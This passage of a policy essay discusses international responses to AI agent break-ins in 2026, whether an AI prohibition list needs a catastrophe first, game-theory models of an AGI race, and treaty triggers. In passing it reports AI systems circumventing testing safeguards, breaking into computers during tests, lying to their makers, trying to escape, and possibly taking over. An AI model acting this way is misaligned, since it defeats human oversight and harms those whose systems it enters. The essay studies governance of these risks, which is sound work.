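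The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models is the response most clearly linked to the break-ins. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it in New York with the backing of 22 leaders in all, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". But the break-ins were not the only cause. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG he was responding to concerns from within AI companies. Two weeks earlier, a former Anthropic researcher had publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several chief executives had then called for slower development.

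The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability. Støre compared it to the IAEA, the nuclear agency.

The text has no red lines. The organisers also decided not to ask for a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), and Stubb hoped that the United States and China would join later. The first signatories did not include either country, or Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

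At a summit that ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on what they called "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Tribune compares the channel with the 1963 hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but points out that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident was. Nobody has said which AI incidents would call for a message or what each government would owe the other. The early-warning convention adopted after Chernobyl settled both questions for nuclear accidents.

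Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court could enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

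Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, made more specific promises in a declaration that French president Emmanuel Macron arranged on 9 November. They promised to disclose known risks, test for malicious use and loss of control, and provide ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The last promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that nobody can shut down. The French government's statement included no timetable or penalties. Britain plans to raise the subject at the G20, the group of large economies, when it becomes chair in 2027.

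*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt promises of this kind. AI developers write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The paper compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose safety Boeing's own employees largely certified on the regulator's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed. The outside auditors in the White House accord would help only if they could publish their findings or stop a release.

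Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, governments have not adopted any binding rule in response, whereas they adopted binding rules five months after Chernobyl. The break-in did far less harm than Chernobyl, and no international body has had the job of drafting rules for AI agents, a job the IAEA had for nuclear accidents.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues against waiting for a world agreement. He told cash.ch, in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that negotiating one would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour. He is right that breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most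 countries. But hacking laws generally punish people who intend to break in, and it isn't clear whom a court could convict when an AI agent breaks in during a test without being told to.

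## Would a short list of prohibitions for a world with advanced AI need a catastrophe first?

Laws against hacking and murder would still apply to people who use very capable AI, but they mostly work by punishing offenders afterwards, which is little use if one person could kill millions. One proposed answer is a post-AI prohibition list, a short set of rules that would bind everyone once very capable AI exists, enforced by an institution with no wider mandate. The list might forbid making pathogens that could start a pandemic, building AI that nobody can shut down, or using AI to seize a country. It would leave people and governments otherwise free to do as they liked.

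### A short list with a powerful enforcer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. He worries about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would destroy a city whatever the penalty.

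He calls the world's present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, states can't reliably cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. He argues that if the urn contains a black ball, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it leaves that condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's output for more than a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel sure there is no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know whether there is one.

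Some black balls would tempt states more than lone killers, and he names AI as a possible source of a weapon that would give an advantage to whoever strikes first. He writes that the solution would be trivial with effective global governance, because the governing body could prohibit all states from using the technology destructively.

Enforcing even a short list of prohibitions would be a huge undertaking. To show what full prevention might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while software watches for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost $140 per person a year. An institution allowed to punish only a few acts might still have to watch almost everything to prevent them. Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use such a system against opponents, and that a world authority captured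 by a bad ideology might never give up power. Many governments would therefore object to the enforcer even if they agreed with every item on the list.

### The case that a catastrophe must come first

The historical case that a catastrophe would have to come first is fairly strong. None of the eight core prohibitions came before the harm it forbids, and the weapons bans that did come early mostly covered things governments could do without. Under a list for advanced AI, the most powerful governments would have to limit the technology they compete over most and let inspectors check that they comply.

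Few people also act on an abstract danger. Someone may know for years that his diet is bad for him and change it only after an alarming blood test. Bostrom makes a similar point about his imaginary bomb. Before any explosion, a government that tried to close its physics departments without explaining why would face enormous opposition. After a few cities had been destroyed, he thinks, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. For dangers that give no such evidence, he writes, the will to act "may never materialize".

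However, this argument is mainly about what voters would accept from their own government, but the list requires governments to agree with each other. Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that atomic weapons were terrible, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Rules that people accept during a catastrophe may also be bad. If catastrophes influence which drafts governments adopt, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon would favour drafts with mass surveillance and preventive detention over drafts that limit what AI companies may build.

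### The case that fear would be enough

Some AI safety campaigners reply that pandemics and reactor accidents are the wrong comparison, because politicians were unlikely to be among the victims and so could wait for those disasters to happen before acting. An AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, including presidents and their families, and there might be no smaller accident beforehand. On this view, leaders who understood the danger would treat it like a hostile power's war plans, which governments prepare for without waiting to be invaded.

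Campaigners also point out that concern about AI grew quickly in 2026, before any mass harm, and that the July break-ins prompted 22 leaders to call for controls even though they killed nobody. Anger about lost jobs might also lead to restrictions, whatever people think about the risk of extinction.

They most often cite nuclear weapons, because governments grasped what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had built one, but what governments did next doesn't help their case. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, persuaded Albert Einstein to join him in warning President Roosevelt. The American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, largely for fear that Germany would get there first. Nuclear war has also threatened leaders' own lives since the 1950s, and they responded by building bunkers and many more warheads, setting up hotlines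 and agreeing to limit the number of weapons.

So personal danger gives leaders a reason to ban a technology only if they think it is dangerous whoever has it. An American president who believes that superintelligence would kill Americans and Chinese alike has good reason to stop it everywhere, but one who thinks the danger is that China gets it first has reason to speed up. Whether fear would be enough to produce a ban depends mostly on what the leaders of the United States and China come to believe, and so far both governments have acted more as if the danger is the other getting it first.

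### What a useful disaster would look like

A disaster might not change those beliefs either. To lead governments to restrict AI, it would have to come early enough to leave time for a response, and be vivid and sudden enough for people to remember it as a single event. It would also have to surprise people, and they would have to blame AI for it and want less AI rather than more. The table applies these conditions to two disasters that people often mention.

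| Condition | Pandemic that somebody made with AI's help | AI-run cyberattack on power or water |
|---|---|---|
| Early enough | Doubtful, since it could overwhelm governments while AI work continued | Probably |
| Vivid | Yes | Yes, if the supply stayed off for days |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, since attacks may worsen gradually |
| Surprising | Yes | Doubtful, since experts have predicted it for years |
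| People blame AI | Doubtful | Probably |
| People want less AI | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A pandemic started with AI's help would be terrible enough to prompt a prohibition, but people might never connect it with AI. As with COVID-19, scientists might never agree where it came from, and examining the virus would not show whether AI had helped make it. An AI company might find the conversations if it had kept records, but a careful attacker would spread the questions over several accounts or run a freely available model on his own computer. During a pandemic, governments would also want all the help with vaccines that AI could give.

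A cyberattack might not prompt new prohibitions, because people are used to cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack made little impression elsewhere. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States, but within weeks most people had moved on. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used its model to carry out most of an espionage campaign, it argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. Companies would probably make the same argument after a worse attack, and they might be right.

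An accident in which a company's own system kills people without anyone telling it to would fit the conditions better. Nobody could blame a foreign enemy or a terrorist, and a promise of better defences would sound weak coming from the company that had caused the harm. The July break-ins were accidents of this kind, but nobody died in them.

### Why clear warnings may never come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that nobody should count on even that. The essay accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the harm an AI does would not grow in step with its abilities, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. While a system is too weak to succeed, its attempts look like curiosities. They recall people saying around 2010 that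 the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They expect such attempts to be old news by the time one succeeds.

They also think that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any clear disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping him make a weapon, for example, the company could answer that the model was too stupid to see through the trick and that the solution is a smarter model.

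Their example of a wasted warning is COVID-19, which may have come from a laboratory. They argue that this possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses deadlier or more infectious. Few laboratories do such research, and they think it has brought very little benefit, but by August 2025 it was continuing in most of the world. They contrast this with the fire that killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the craft, so they could find the probable causes and fix them. AI companies can't trace a model's behaviour back to its cause, so they might not know what to change even after an accident that everyone took seriously.

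Yudkowsky and Soares are probably too confident that no dangerous system would fail in public. Clever people often act rashly, and an AI that expected its makers to replace it might try to escape before it was ready. Officials have also become less dismissive since the two wrote, as the responses to the July break-ins show. But none of those responses was a binding rule, so the result is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted than to what people waiting for a warning shot hope for.

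Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a minor disaster could lead to a major ban, and their example is the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want a halt to superintelligence should have their plans ready too. The precedent is uncomfortable because people with much worse plans could use the same opportunity.

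### A race in which the size of the disaster does not matter

Even a disaster that everyone understood might not slow the leading countries. David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he first released that December, sets out a simple model of two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. If a system turns out safe, it is worth V in total, and the country that deployed second gets a share S of that. If it turns out unsafe, both countries suffer a loss of D. The chance that it is safe is p, and building it costs I. The expected payoffs are:

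- Deploying first: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The term for the disaster is the same in both lines, because an AI catastrophe would also reach the country that waited, so D cancels out when a government compares the two options. The government prefers to go first whenever V is more than I / ((1 − 2S) × p).

As an invented example, suppose V is 4, I is 1, p is 80 per cent, and the country that comes second gets nothing.

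| Outcome | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 | 3.2 − 8 − 1 = −5.8 |
| Rival deploys first | −4 | −8 |
| Advantage of going first | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Each country expects to lose by deploying, but it expects to lose more if only its rival deploys, so both deploy. Tan calls the range of values of V in which this happens the "suicide region". Going first is better than coming second once V passes 1.25, but deployment is worth its risks only once V passes 6.25. Raising the loss from the disaster to 40 leaves the lower limit unchanged and moves the upper one to 11.25, so a worse disaster widens the region.

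Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more cautious. In the AI race he describes, a country that waits has no such protection.

He also describes a "saviour's trap". Suppose each government thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only a 70 per cent chance. Going first then looks better by a further tenth of D, which is 2 in the first column and 4 in the second. On these assumptions, a warning shot that makes disaster look worse speeds up the race.

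### What would break this result

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other will deploy. The bottom row of the table is the best outcome for both countries, but Tan treats the race as already under way and does not let them choose it. Suppose instead that a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival will also hold back. If a disaster would mean a loss of 20, holding back is the better choice when q is above 55 per cent. If the loss would be 40, q need only be above 27.5 per cent. Once there is some trust, the size of the disaster matters again, and a frightening event makes cooperation easier by lowering the trust each side needs.

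Tan cites a game-theory model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that supports the same conclusion. In it, both sides can stably cooperate when the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan says their result differs from his because they model the choice before the race begins. But governments have also stopped arms races partway through, as the naval powers did in 1922.

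Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes only what governments believe about D. An accident with a misbehaving AI is at least as much evidence about p, the chance that the next system will be safe, and p doesn't cancel. If p falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the value of V above which a country prefers to go first rises from 1.25 to 2.5. That would not stop the race in the example, where V is 4, but it would delay a race over a smaller prize. Tan does not analyse the case where one country would suffer more from a disaster than the other, leaving it for later work.

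His own remedies change the payoffs:

- **Liability.** A country or company would deposit money before deploying and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help.
- **Sharing the prize.** In the example, neither country would have a reason to rush if the one that came second got about 34 per cent of the benefits. With about 44 per cent, neither would rush at any value of V until deployment was worth its risks to both countries together.
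- **Verification.** Inspectors could show each side that the other was years away from deploying. But if they showed that a rival was nearly ready, the slower country might deploy an unsafe system at once.

Liability requires a regulator that could take money from the American or Chinese government, and an agreement would have to create roughly that. Sharing the prize is more realistic, at least while neither country knows who will win. Tan's model is best read as describing what happens if governments can't trust or check each other at all. It shows that fear of disaster isn't enough without some reason to expect the rival to stop, but not that warning shots are useless.

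### The odds with and without a disaster

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose governments have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing on the list without a disaster, and that AI will eventually cause a disaster if they don't agree. Suppose also that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the first disaster with its governments intact and that, if it does, there is a 30 per cent chance of an agreement in time to prevent a worse one. The chance that the first disaster leads to agreement in time is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent.

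An agreement is more than twice as likely to come through a disaster (24 per cent) as through trying now (10 per cent). But campaigners can try now and, if they fail, try again after a disaster, which gives a total chance of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.24, or about 32 per cent. Waiting for the disaster instead gives a 24 per cent chance of an agreement, a 56 per cent chance of surviving without one, and a 20 per cent chance of not surviving.

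| Assumptions | Agreement without a disaster | First disaster survivable | Then agreement in time | Disaster route | Both routes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 80% | 30% | 24% | 32% |
| Catastrophe strictly necessary | 0% | 80% | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| First disaster usually fatal | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% | 18% |
| Good preparation for a disaster | 10% | 80% | 60% | 48% | 53% |

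In the starting case, doubling the chance of agreement after a disaster adds about 22 percentage points to the overall chance, while doubling the chance of agreement beforehand adds 8. If the first disaster is usually fatal, the two doublings add about the same amount. Much of the work is the same either way, since a tested draft and a trained inspectorate would be useful before or after a disaster.

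Both numbers in this calculation must describe the same disaster, but it is easy to imagine a mild one for the first and a terrible one for the second. An early accident with a weak system might be 95 per cent survivable but have only a 10 per cent chance of producing an agreement, which makes 9.5 per cent. A near-takeover by a powerful system might be 30 per cent survivable and have a 60 per cent chance of producing one, which makes 18 per cent. Combining the higher number from each gives 57 per cent, but a disaster that survivable is unlikely to have that high a chance of producing an agreement.

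The sum also leaves out the people who would die in a survivable disaster, because it counts only agreements. And it assumes that AI is dangerous enough to cause such a disaster, which many people dispute. If they are right, the list may be unnecessary, and creating an enforcer for it would add risk without any benefit.

### Who would write the list

The victors of 1945 still had to bargain because they needed votes in the US Senate, one another's armies, and the participation of dozens of smaller governments to make the United Nations worth having.

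A government or company that controlled by far the strongest AI might not have to bargain. If its systems could do the work of scientists, soldiers and officials, it would need few allies and might not even need its own citizens. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project", in which the American government races ahead and takes unilateral control of AI development everywhere. They advise against it, partly because it could lead to war, a power grab at home or loss of control over the AI.

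Such a winner could impose a list of prohibitions without any catastrophe and without anyone's agreement. The list might be sensible, since no ruler wants people making plagues at home. But it would probably also forbid anyone else to build a comparable AI while leaving the winner free to use its own. The veto let five states escape enforcement of the ban on force. The winner's exemption would go further, because other governments would have no organisation to leave and no army that could resist.

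Governments therefore have a reason to negotiate before they know who will win. While the United States and China both fear coming second, each might accept limits on the winner that it would reject once it was clearly ahead. That reason doesn't depend on a catastrophe, and they might lose it by waiting for one.

### Who would be left to write it

The people who signed the UN Charter had survived the war, and their governments, courts and telegraph offices still worked, at least in the countries that did most of the drafting. Scher and colleagues distinguish between AI disasters that people could recover from and one that nobody could. They think humanity could probably survive economic collapse, war, engineered diseases and AI-assisted tyranny, though some of these might be worse than anything before. If an AI became able to take power from humans permanently, they could not meet afterwards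 to agree on prohibitions.

The first AI catastrophe might leave too few survivors to learn from it, which is the biggest difference from every other case in the history of these prohibitions. After one genocide, the world can still ban genocide. The claim that prohibitions need a catastrophe first rests on events that enough people survived to learn from, and if nobody had survived, there would be no record. We therefore can't infer from this history how likely the first AI catastrophe is to be survivable.

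Even a survivable disaster might not leave anyone in a good position to write rules. In 1945 the countries with the most influence had just won the war, and the men they blamed were in prison. After an AI disaster there might be no victors, and the AI might still be running on computers that nobody could find.

### Treaties with triggers

If a disaster or other alarming event might create an opportunity for a treaty, governments could write it now and agree on what would bring it into effect. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want humanity to be able to carry one out. Without that ability, a government that suddenly wanted a halt would first have to locate the chips.

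Others have concentrated on the text or on the signal:

- *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the same website as the Yudkowsky and Soares essay, offers sample articles and the historical precedents for them. Its writers say that they are not policymakers and that several separate treaties would probably share the work.
- IST's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and passing them to policymakers in time.
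- The philosopher William MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposed an international convention that would meet when AI reached an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, with technical benchmarks as a guide. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month, and countries that verifiably did the same could send delegates to help write the treaties.

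MacAskill's trigger is a level of AI ability rather than a disaster. If it worked, governments would have a fixed date and a shared sense of urgency without anyone dying. He sees several weaknesses, including that a month might be too long if the leading country is only a few months ahead, and that it gives rivals more time to steal the leader's models.

The best argument for writing a trigger down in advance is that people change it when they reach it. Many people who once said to stop if an AI lied to its makers had found reasons to carry on by the time one did. A government that has signed a definition can still break its promise, but it can't easily claim that the promise was about something else.

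Signing would also demand little today, but the agreement would become hard to keep once the trigger was reached. A president who had agreed to stop at a certain level of AI ability would have to do so just when continuing looked most profitable, and when Tan's model predicts a sprint. A treaty's conditions may also never be met. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 depended on a disarmament plan that never came. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and it is still not in force because several, including the United States and China, have not.

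The choice of trigger is therefore the hardest part of the design. A death toll is easy to verify but may come too late, an objection Tan also makes to any liability that depends on the catastrophe itself. The amount of computing used in training can be measured beforehand but becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. A test result, such as an AI copying itself to another computer without permission, is a more direct sign of danger, but companies could avoid such a result by not running the test. A panel of experts could weigh all of these, provided no government could block its decision.

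Some parts of the treaty can't wait for a trigger. Inspectors need to know where the large groups of chips are before they can check that anyone has switched them off, and finding out would take at least months. A workable version would start monitoring when governments signed and hold back only the restrictions until the trigger. That would make signing harder, since the United States and China would have to let inspectors in before anything had gone wrong.
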